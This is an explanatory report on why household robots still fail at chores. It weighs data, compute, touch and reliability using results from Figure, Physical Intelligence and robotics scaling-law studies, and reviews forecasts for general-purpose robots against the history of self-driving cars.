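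If on-board computing were the main obstacle, robots that use remote chips should already be reliable. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 runs on a datacentre chip, but usually succeeds only 60–80% of the time on new tasks. The chip could hold a larger model than π0.7, which has just 5 billion parameters, so the robot's battery is not what has kept the model small. Humanoids may still need better chips before they can move smoothly. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of robot models on current hardware and concluded that responsive, dexterous humanoids need substantially more processing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency.

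### Data

Figure's test in 30 homes provides the most direct evidence about data. The company compared two policies that used the same robots, network design, training settings and recordings of the three chores. Only one had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. That policy completed 56% of its trials, and the other completed 9%. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the trials were blind and the better policy succeeded in 237 of 420.

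Since the robots were identical, their hardware can't explain why the version without pretraining failed so often. But pretraining adds compute as well as data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Figure could have spent the same compute on more training with the chore recordings, but a network trained repeatedly on the same examples tends to memorise them, so the broad data probably made the extra compute useful.

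爱范儿 reports that no chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of Index, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from rehearsing those chores. But Figure told 腾讯科技 that Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be nearly 1,000 hours. The robot may have had a lot of relevant material even though each chore was a small part of the collection.

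Another comparison also supports broad training. The Toyota Research Institute tested a pretrained model, adapted to each task, against networks trained for one task only. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones.

Varied data mostly helps robots cope with unfamiliar places, but unfamiliarity is not their only problem. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 with data from about 104 homes. In new homes it did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, but it often needed more than one try. Figure's latest policy, using half as much task data, did about as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the company's previous policy had done in a single place where it had trained. Evidently, training in that place did not make the previous policy reliable there, and robots still make many mistakes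 in rooms they know.

### Fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain assessed what robots could do in February 2026 on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They chose tasks with economic value, skills that could be useful elsewhere, and enough public evidence to judge. For each task, they evaluated the best robot of any shape on how often it succeeded, how fast it was, what it cost and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or have a person steering them.

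| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, with severe restrictions | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
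| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a few places | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and meet its safety and quality standards | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting structures underwater |

The six household tasks are all in the first three categories. Warehouse picking is the only production task that involves handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stores items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works in an area without people, barely moves and calls for help with items it can't handle.

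Towel folding shows how much variety affects reliability. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder clothes such as jeans. These figures come from different companies and robots, so the variety of clothes does not explain all of the difference. Still, DYNA's results show that robots can handle soft cloth reliably for months if every piece is nearly the same.

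Furniture assembly is at the opposite extreme. No robot has completed it even once, so reliability can't be the main obstacle. A robot at Berkeley could hold planks in position for a simple shelf, but it worked with only one kind of plank, one of the planks had special handles, and a person put in all the screws. No robot had taken out the rubbish from start to finish either. One had put a bag in an outdoor bin and another had carried a bag through a building, but neither had taken the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut.

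Much of the evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations, and Rivière and Denain had to leave out chores for which there was too little evidence. Their selection may therefore make robots look better than they are. Independent comparisons are rare and have problems of their own. RoboArena ranks robot policies by having volunteers test pairs of them, but some teams volunteered to test policies and often failed to finish the evaluations they had taken on, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

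Since February, robots have tidied and done laundry outside the laboratory, but not dependably. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, reports that Figure's robots made beds successfully in 67% of trials in unfamiliar homes but put away all the toys in only 40%. If Figure ran the same number of trials for each chore, the success rate for towels was about 62%. In May 2026, the San Francisco company Gatsby began selling apartment cleaning by humanoid robot for $150 a visit, close to the $175 that Rivière and Denain give as the average price of a professional cleaner in the US. A paid service shows customer interest, but it is evidence of the robots' skill only to the extent that they work without human control.

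About 7,000 humanoids were in industrial and professional use in 2025, while manufacturers shipped tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. At a technology fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, 龚 saw two wheeled robots make a bed together, each holding a corner of the cover and waiting if the other lost its grip. But 龚 also saw a robot dog fail to demonstrate finding lost objects because of the crowd, and another robot that responded late or not at all.

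### Why navigation came first

Robots already deliver meals, inspect pipelines and carry goods through warehouses. Rivière and Denain say this is because navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation does. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Suppose a robot's position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. It will almost never be 10 centimetres off, so it can pass through a doorway with that much room to spare. But it will be within 5 millimetres of its target only 38% of the time, which is not often enough to put a key in a lock reliably. It can correct its aim with its cameras, but each correction takes time and may disturb what it is touching.

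Cars also had the advantage of producing a lot of data. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* points out that Tesla's customers record journeys as they drive, and that the company uses the recordings to train its software. Roads are less varied than homes, too. Cars alone therefore can't show whether data or tolerance for error made the difference.

Other vehicles help to separate the two. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where it had no earlier flights to learn from and signals took too long for a person to steer it. Underwater robots work commercially without anything like Tesla's fleet. These machines rely on engineers' models of how they move, which work well because the machines rarely have to touch anything. The best four-legged robots and many underwater ones are also in use despite hardware limits, such as batteries that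 last only about two hours.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network for balance and whole-body movement that was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, and then worked directly on real robots. To teach object handling, Figure used recordings of people. The prediction that the best robots would depend on real data has come true for manipulation but not for walking. The prediction that simulation would use most of the computing has been less accurate, because several leading developers train on recordings instead.

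### Mistakes in a game and in a home

A game agent can make many mistakes and still win. If OpenAI Five had chosen badly in 1% of the 20,000 timesteps of a game, it would have made 200 bad decisions, most of which would have lost it a little gold or time. It only had to do better overall than opponents who also made mistakes. When it lost, someone could start another game.

Many chores count as done only if every part succeeds. In Figure's test, the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys. If it has the same chance q of dealing with each toy, and the attempts are independent, it finishes a room of 14 toys with probability q¹⁴. The 40% success rate then implies

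q = 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.937

The robot fails with about one toy in 16. To finish 99% of rooms, it would need

q = 0.99^(1/14) ≈ 0.9993

or one failure in 1,400 toys. The failure rate for each toy would have to fall nearly 90-fold, even though the robot already handles 94% of toys correctly.

Robots can reach that reliability more easily by recovering from mistakes than by avoiding them. If the robot noticed every failure and each new try had the same chance of success, two more tries would reduce the failure rate from 6.3% to 0.025%, which is lower than necessary. Figure's robots could try again, so their remaining failures probably include toys they overlooked or kept failing to pick up for the same reason. Retrying doesn't help when the robot hasn't seen the toy, or when the damage can't be undone, as with a broken glass.

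The reliability a household robot needs therefore depends on what happens when it fails. A robot that does ten chores a day and succeeds 99% of the time fails about 36 times a year. Few owners will mind if each failure is a crumpled shirt, and Rivière and Denain think a robot that can fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. But it would be intolerable if one of those 36 failures hurt a child.

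Products such as ChatGPT and AI image generators spread quickly despite frequent mistakes, because a person looks at each result before using it. A home robot is useful mainly if nobody has to watch it. This suggests that unsupervised machines should take a long time to go from a good demonstration to a product, as self-driving cars did. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

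The places where robots have been used also fit the prediction. Vulcan has people on call. A company called Loki ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for six months and needed people to steer them remotely in many unusual situations. At Wuzhen, two Chinese robotics companies told 龚 that they would start in places such as hotels and laundries and move into homes later. Tasks in hotels are more predictable than in homes, but robots can also collect experience there, so this strategy makes sense whether the main problem is reliability or data.

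Reliability is a standard a robot must meet, so it does not explain why the robot falls short. Figure's robots failed 91% of the time without broad pretraining and 44% of the time with it, so some of what looks like a reliability problem is a shortage of experience. But the high standard does explain why robots with useful skills are still not for sale as household help.

### Touch and the limits of robot bodies

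In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. They film people's hands at work, but skilled handling depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he stands to gain if humanoids fail, but his argument doesn't depend on the shape of the robot.

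Brooks points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, dropped a match and could not pick it up from the table. She could see as well as before and could still feel with the rest of her hand.

Brooks also explains why more video might not solve the problem. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models learned from data that people had already found good ways to record. Engineers developing the telephone had worked out which parts of the sound people need to hear to understand speech. Cameras preserve the arrangement of a scene, and writing divides language into reusable pieces. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record a touch, send it and play it back. If Brooks is right, robots lack both the sensors to record touch and the data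 those sensors would provide, so the hardware and data explanations partly overlap.

In September 2025 Holson, who works with Brooks, published a test that seemed likely to support this view. It listed 15 chores for humanoid robots, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and hanging up a shirt, and Holson expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them using robots with cameras and no force sensors. People had steered the robots through each task hundreds of times to produce the training data. Holson had thought that the key and the peanut butter would require a sense of force. But a camera on the wrist can show a knife bending or bread being squashed, and the network can learn to judge force from those images.

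This is good evidence that robots can do more without touch than Brooks expected, but Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. They also took about five times as long as a person to turn a key. Similarly, the woman with numbed fingertips still lit her match, but slowly and after many failed attempts. Touch may matter more for doing a task quickly and dependably than for doing it once.

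A more direct way to test the hardware is to have a person control the robot in place of the network. Anything the person can make the robot do is within the hardware's abilities. Robots trained on teleoperated demonstrations pass this test almost by definition, because someone had to complete each task with the robot before the network could copy it. When Loki's robots got stuck and a remote operator could help, the problem was likewise in the software.

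The test has two limits. Companies choose tasks that their robots can do, so successful demonstrations are weak evidence about the chores they left out. And if an operator fails, the controls may be at fault instead of the robot's body. Holson notes that operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrist or control its fingers separately, and estimates the precision of typical demonstrations at 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel but not to thread a needle.

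In the shirt-folding test with unfamiliar industrial arms, π0.7 did as well as the experienced operators, so the network was not what limited performance. The 20% of failures that the operators and the network had in common came from the arms, the controls or a lack of practice with them, and better hardware might remove some of them.

Robot hands need improvement. The most common design is still a pair of flat fingers that open and close, which dates from the 1960s, and Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms. But in the test in 30 homes, robots with the same hardware completed six times as many trials after broad pretraining. Training accounted for most of the difference between the two policies, though limits in touch and hand design may explain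 some of the remaining failures.

### How the explanations score

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training compute | More compute produces more capable robots | π0.5 tidied new bedrooms with 1/41 of PaLM-SayCan's compute; large language models mostly help with planning | Not the main limit so far, though large runs on broad data are only beginning |
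| Too little varied experience | Broader data improves the same robot | Success in new homes rose from 9% to 56% | Best supported, but familiar rooms don't make robots reliable |
| Inaccurate simulators | The best robots learn from real data | True for handling objects, false for walking and balance | Supported for manipulation |
| Expensive simulators | Simulation takes up most of the computing | Several leading developers train on recordings instead | Weak, except for cloth and crowded scenes |
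| Clumsy hands and poor touch | Skilled operators fail with the same robot | Operators can do many chores, but slowly and imprecisely | Secondary for simple chores, probably important for fine work |
| Too little on-board computing | Robots with remote chips are reliable | π0.7 uses a remote chip and still fails 20–40% of the time on new tasks | Restricts model size, but isn't the main cause of failure |
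| Homes require very low failure rates | Robots first find work where mistakes are cheap or help is near | Navigation, warehouses and commercial laundries came first | Explains where robots work, but not why they make mistakes |

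## Forecasting how the cost of physical skill changes with scale

Raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99.9% makes its failures 50 times rarer. That could take 50 times as much data or 18,000 times as much, depending on how quickly failures decline as data grows. Researchers have measured this decline for a few games and many simple robot tasks, but not for housework at the reliability a home needs. Forecasts of general-purpose robots therefore depend largely on judgement. The earliest is for 2026, and some give no date.

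### How to make a forecast

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how performance changes with data, compute or the size of the network. A forecast based on one has five steps:

1. Choose a task and a success rate. "Fold any towel in any home, 99.9% of the time" is precise enough to test, while "do housework" is not. A developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of having reached 99.9%.
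2. Train several policies on different amounts of data, and measure how often each one fails.
3. Fit a curve. The usual choice is a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to 1/Dᵃ, where D is the amount of data and a is the exponent.
4. Extend the curve to the target, and price the data and compute it calls for.
5. Change one assumption at a time to see which moves the answer most.

Suppose a policy fails 20% of the time after 100 hours of practice and 10% after 400 hours. Four times the data halved the failure rate, so a = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Getting from 10% to 1% then takes 10^(1/0.5) = 100 times the data, or 40,000 hours. At $38 an hour, those hours would cost about $1.5 million.

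If the second policy had failed 11% of the time instead of 10%, the exponent would be 0.43 and the forecast would be 104,000 hours, or $4 million. A hundred test attempts are too few to distinguish 10% from 11%. Forecasts from small experiments are this sensitive to measurement error, so it is worth leaving the largest run out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts it.

### Scaling laws for games

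Game scores are hard to extrapolate because they don't rise steadily with skill. In StarPilot, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured skill by the compute needed to reach a given score. Their scaling law helps divide a compute budget between a larger network and more practice, but it can't predict what score a larger budget will produce.

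For CoinRun, a game in which the player either reaches a coin at the end of the level or doesn't, a more useful measure was the ratio of failures to successes. This ratio was proportional to compute to the power −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one, so ten times the compute reduced it by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. These exponents assume that the network grows along with the amount of practice, and more practice alone would have reduced the ratio less.

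Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether reinforcement learning scaling laws predict the results of larger runs (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). They used two games, StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with levels full of enemies. They replaced scores with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every agent played the same levels, and for each pair of agents, the one that scored higher on a level counted as the winner. The researchers fitted a line to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended it to runs 10 and 100 times larger.

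| Run | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10 times more compute | 1,152 | 1,111 | 5.8 points too high |
| Craftax, 10 times more compute | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6.4 points too low |
| StarPilot, 100 times more compute | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11.3 points too high |
| Craftax, 100 times more compute | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11.4 points too high |

The largest runs performed about as well as the lines predicted for runs with a little under half as much compute. Most budgets could cover an error of that size. But both lines overestimated performance at 100 times the compute, which may mean that progress was starting to slow. Even these runs used only about 1/6,700 of OpenAI Five's compute.

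By following the law, the researchers also set a record in Craftax, scoring 54.0% against the previous best of 20.6%. Their agent played 135 billion frames, while the earlier one had played 4 billion. They were trying to make the best use of their compute, which makes sense when frames are easy to generate. Experience is much harder to collect with a robot, so a robotics project would need to economise on experience instead.

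Craftax also produced an exception to the overall trend. At 10¹⁴ FLOP the larger of two networks did better, at 3 × 10¹⁴ the smaller one did, and at 10¹⁵ the larger one was ahead again. The researchers think the agent first learned to fight and then found that entering the dungeon earned more reward. The first level lets players skip the fighting, so the agent stopped fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, and the smaller network had seen more of the game for the same compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues conclude that a single law may not hold in every environment. Housework has many goals that could compete in a similar way, such as speed and care.

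### Scaling laws for robots

Most robot studies vary the amount of data because data is scarce. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and fitted a separate power law to each suitable experiment.

| Experiments | Number | Mean exponent for data | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times |
| On real robots | 24 | 0.357 | 7 times |
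| Familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 87 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and ignores any failures that no amount of data would remove. The bottom two rows matter most for a household robot. More data of the same kind helps much less with unfamiliar tasks than with familiar ones. Sartor and Thompson also quote exponents of 0.446 to 0.844 from a study that instead increased the number of objects and places, which imply that halving the failures takes only 2 to 5 times as many objects and places.

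These averages are a poor basis for a forecast, and Sartor and Thompson say they did not intend them as one. Many experiments had only two or three data points, and the typical one covered a tenfold range of data. The averages leave out the 13% of experiments with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which more data made the robot worse. The best success rates averaged 67%, which means few experiments came near 99.9%. Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but the comparison is weak because it sets robots' failure rates against a different quantity, language models' errors in predicting text.

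Newer experiments use more data. Zheng, Niu and colleagues trained robot policies on first-person video of people at work (*EgoScale*, 2026). *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), *Motus2* (2026) and *IronMind* (2026) describe similar experiments with first-person recordings, while *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) covers recordings from robots.

| Study | Data | Range tested | Result |
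|---|---|---|---|
| *Elucidating the Design Space* | Robot recordings | 200–3,000 hours | Success in unfamiliar situations rose by about the same amount with each doubling |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | Human video | 0–7,831 hours | Success on four real tasks rose at every step |
| *IronMind* | First-person recordings | 250–10,000 hours | Prediction error fell by 0.058 with each tenfold increase |
| *EgoScale* | Human video | 1,000–20,000 hours | Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
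| *Motus2* | Human video from paired cameras | 2,000–20,000 hours | Prediction error fell by about the same amount with each doubling |

None of these experiments reached a point where more data stopped helping. Two of them also help to separate the effect of data from that of compute, which Figure's test in 30 homes could not fully do. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* gave every version the same number of training steps, and *Elucidating the Design Space* kept the compute budget fixed, so the improvement came from the additional recordings.

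However, the gain from each doubling of data cannot stay constant all the way to perfect reliability. In *EgoScale*, each tenfold increase in video added about 0.32 to a score that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. If that trend continued, the score would reach its maximum of 1.0 at about 170,000 hours and then exceed it, so the curve must flatten somewhere. Generalist has already trained a model on three times as much data and says the model does not solve all tasks. These laws can help estimate the gain from the next doubling, but not the amount of data needed to eliminate the last few failures.

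It is also unclear whether a lower prediction error makes a robot more successful. In *EgoScale*, lower error was closely correlated with greater success. But in *IronMind*, 40 times as much data reduced one measure of the hand's distance from its target only from 37.8 to 25.8 centimetres, in a test where the policy could not correct itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no dependable link yet between prediction error and success, and no exponents that hold across tasks.

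A network's size can also limit how much it gains from more data. According to the survey, Generalist found that networks of about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those of 7 billion or more kept improving. Someone forecasting from the smaller networks would have wrongly concluded that more data had stopped helping. Generalist uses its own scaling laws to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need.

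### From 95% to 99.9%

Suppose a robot succeeds at folding laundry 95% of the time after 100 hours of practice, and its developer wants 99.9%. Failures have to fall from 5% to 0.1%, which is 50-fold. Under a power law, the data has to grow by

50^(1/a)

The robot needs 50 times as much data if a is 1, and 50^2.5, or about 18,000, times as much if a is 0.4. Both exponents are assumptions. An exponent of 0.4 is close to Sartor and Thompson's average for familiar tasks and to the CoinRun result, although the CoinRun result is for compute. An exponent of 1 is at the top of the range that Sartor and Thompson analysed.

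The table prices each case at $38 an hour, with 1,000 robots practising 20 hours a day.

| Exponent | Increase in data | Practice | Cost | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 50 times | 5,000 hours | $190,000 | 6 hours |
| 0.4 (assumed) | 18,000 times | 1.8 million hours | $67 million | 3 months |
| 0.276 (average of all experiments) | 1.4 million times | 143 million hours | $5.4 billion | 20 years |

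Reducing the price of a robot-hour from $38 to $10 makes each total about four times smaller, while changing the exponent from 0.4 to 0.276 makes the total 81 times larger. A developer who wants a better forecast should therefore measure the exponent before getting a more accurate quote for robots.

The exponent depends heavily on how much precision the task requires. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a hole. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the exponent was 0.72, so cutting failures 50-fold would take about 230 times as much data. With the same arm and learning method but only 4 millimetres of clearance, the exponent was 0.19, and the same reduction would take nearly 900 million times as much data.

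Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate when the clearance is P:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here m, n and c are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the first term grows without limit, so c is the tightest clearance the system could manage, however many demonstrations it had. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85 millimetres.

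Better demonstrations lowered c to 1.27 millimetres, although they came from a less reliable demonstrator. The original demonstrator realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, but its pauses and corrections made the next action hard for the network to predict. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded about half the time, and the researchers kept only its successes. These experiments were all in simulation, so the exact figures may not hold for real robots, but they suggest that a developer whose progress has stalled should check the cameras and the demonstrations before paying for thousands of times more data.

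A second try can reduce the data needed even more. If the robot notices when it has failed, and its second attempt is independent of the first, it needs a failure rate of only 3.2% per attempt to succeed 99.9% of the time, because 0.032 × 0.032 ≈ 0.001. At an exponent of 0.4, getting from 5% to 3.2% takes about three times as much data, compared with 18,000 times as much to reach 0.1% in a single attempt. The actual reduction would be smaller, because robots often fail again for the same reason. Generalist says some tasks need more than 99% success to be useful, according to The Robot Report.

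### What is getting cheaper

Epoch AI's fitted line for robot training compute rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, or about 4.5-fold a year. This growth in the compute developers use reflects larger budgets as well as cheaper chips. It has been less steady than the fitted line, since no later model in the data exceeds PaLM-SayCan's total from 2022.

The price of computing has fallen. At the rate assumed for today's chips, a dollar buys about 20 times as many operations as it did at the 2019 list price of AlphaStar's chips. Better methods also reduce the compute and data needed for a given level of skill. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives image recognition as an example. Generalist reduced the robot data it needed for a new task from hundreds of hours to about one. But the article warns that robot learning may not improve as fast as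 other AI, because researchers have to test each new idea on real machines.

Cheaper robots would help most with humanoids. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a humanoid's hardware costs $50,000 to $500,000. Spread over three years at 20 hours a day, that is $2.30 to $23 an hour. A $20,000 humanoid, the price Elon Musk has suggested for Tesla's Optimus, would cost 91 cents an hour. VerWey expects hardware to improve more slowly than software, partly because every company uses different parts, which suppliers can't make in large enough numbers to bring prices down. Once the robot costs a dollar or two an hour, the attendant's wages make up most of the hourly cost.

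Income from robots that work while they collect data could pay those wages. VerWey describes a loop in which better AI makes robots more useful, sales attract investment, and better hardware collects more data to improve the AI. In theory, this could produce steady gains like those Moore's law describes for computer chips. The roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional use in 2025 would collect 20 million hours of data a year if they worked eight hours a day. If they all folded laundry, they would supply the 1.8 million hours in the example in about a month, and the 143 million in seven years.

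Most of them do other work, though, and a robot has to be fairly reliable before anyone will pay for it. There is also no good formula for how quickly such a fleet would improve. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly cover training before release, or extra computing during a single attempt. They do not describe a robot that keeps learning from its work and applies what it has learned to the next task.

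Cheaper computing doesn't speed up physical practice. Cheaper robots and paying customers make larger fleets affordable, and larger fleets collect more hours of practice each day. Better learning methods reduce the number of hours needed, and recordings of people add experience without using robot time.

### Horizon length and biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on scaling laws was about AI in general. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might become transformative, meaning it would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, called biological anchors, used the human brain as a guide to how large a network would have to be. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much training such a network would need, and trends in prices and spending to estimate the year when someone could afford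 it.

Forecasts depend on horizon length, the delay before an action's consequences show, because it affects how much training a network needs. Cotra assumed that the data required is proportional to an "effective horizon length", which also allows for rare or noisy rewards. Under this assumption, a network that has to wait an hour to find out whether it did well needs 3,600 times as much experience as one that can learn from one second at a time. A forecast can therefore move by decades depending on which tasks the forecaster thinks AI must learn.

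The results from Hilton and colleagues partly support this assumption. The amount of practice needed has a fixed part and a part that grows with the delay, so extending the horizon from 1 timestep to 1,001 in the earlier example multiplied the practice by only 11, not by 1,001 as it would under Cotra's rule. For very long horizons the fixed part becomes negligible and Cotra's rule holds, but Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long. They also tested only the delay, not the rare or noisy rewards that Cotra's measure includes.

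Another weak point is the estimate of how fast the best network size grows with the compute budget. It grows as a power of the budget, and Hilton and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.76 for Dota 2, while careful work on language models gives about 0.5. Making a network 1,000 times larger takes about 9,000 times as much compute with the Dota 2 exponent and a million times as much with the language-model exponent. They caution that the method relies on this exponent over a very long extrapolation, and that the exponent is hard to measure precisely.

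For a robot, the method would also have to include the price of robot-hours.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Few predictions about general-purpose robots use a scaling law. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports several predictions from company leaders and their critics. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* reports another from the head of the German company Neura Robotics, and The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) gives an optimistic view from outside the industry.

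| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Humanoids match human ability in 2026 | The advances behind chatbots will carry over to movement |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Reported October 2026 | Optimus could be on public sale by the end of 2027 | The same |
| Head of Neura Robotics | Undated | Robots take over every physical task in 2–5 years | A robot maker's expectation |
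| Morgan Stanley | Reported February and October 2026 | Nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | A market projection |
| The Economist | November 2026 | Humanoids arrive sooner than expected, perhaps first in homes | A briefing on the industry |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Faster gains if data and hardware limits ease, no date | Developers have compute they can't yet use well on robots |
| VerWey | February 2026 | Further delays seem inevitable, no date | Hardware and suppliers are not ready |
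| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | January 2026 | No humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful | Methods that work for language don't work for robots |
| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | Reported October 2026 | More training data will not be the answer, no date | Moving like a person is much harder than looking like one |
| Inference Magazine | Undated | Robots lag even after very powerful AI arrives | People have to build and test new hardware |

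These forecasts are about different things. Musk's only requires Tesla to sell Optimus, so it could come true even if the robot is no good at housework. Huang's is about ability, and with less than a month of 2026 left, the 56% success rate in Figure's test makes it look badly wrong. Morgan Stanley's is about the number of humanoids, which would have to grow from 7,000 in 2025 by about 61% a year for 25 years. A useful product could grow that fast, but the projection assumes that humanoids will be useful.

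Most of the optimists sell robots or chips. Hurst's doubts carry some weight because his company also makes humanoids. But the sceptics rarely name a date, so their forecasts usually can't be checked against a deadline, as Huang's can. One sceptic, Benjie Holson, did make a testable prediction, but Physical Intelligence completed most of the chores he had set much sooner than he expected.

Epoch AI's argument is the easiest to quantify. At 4.5-fold growth a year, closing the hundredfold gap in training compute would take about three years, but a company that already has the chips could close it in a single training run once it had enough suitable data. With Sartor and Thompson's average compute exponent of 0.141, 100 times more compute would cut failures roughly in half. With CoinRun's exponent of 0.40, failures would fall to about a sixth. Either would be a noticeable improvement, but not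 enough to raise a success rate from 95% to 99.9%. The robot estimate comes from only one paper, so the true effect could be quite different.

Inference Magazine makes the most detailed case for a delay, arguing that even perfect software would have to work with weak and insensitive hands. An average man can lift 40 kilograms using both hands, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand could carry 4. AI could suggest better materials and layouts for touch sensors, but someone would still have to make the sensors and test whether they survive a month of hard use.

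A reader of the article replied that a very powerful AI could steer existing robots, as people learn to do within hours. Robots would then be at least as capable as they are under remote control, without new hardware. This argument is convincing for tidying and laundry, which people can already do through a robot. It is weaker for fine work, where human operators also struggle, and it assumes that the AI can react quickly enough.

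### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful check on these forecasts. Waymo began as a project inside Google in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix 11 years later, in October 2020. Holson could first buy a ride in 2024, 15 years after the project began.

It also took a great deal of driving. By January 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 800,000 hours, or 91 years of continuous driving, about 84 times as much practice as Google's waste-sorting robots had. Waymo also used simulation heavily.

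Predictions about self-driving cars were often far too early. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. That is a reason to discount his date for Optimus.

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying bedrooms it had never seen. If home robots take as long from that point as Waymo's cars did, they will be widely available between 2036 and 2040. But the starting point is debatable, because a research robot at Berkeley folded towels in 2010. Counting from then, home robots have already taken longer than the cars did.

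There are good reasons to expect household robots to develop faster than self-driving cars did. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, and its owner can start by giving it only safe chores. Developers also begin with pretrained networks, which Waymo's engineers did not have in 2009. But household robots have to handle objects, whereas cars avoid touching them. Waymo's engineers also mapped each city in detail before starting a service there, while a company selling household robots can't map every customer's kitchen in advance or keep the owner from rearranging it.
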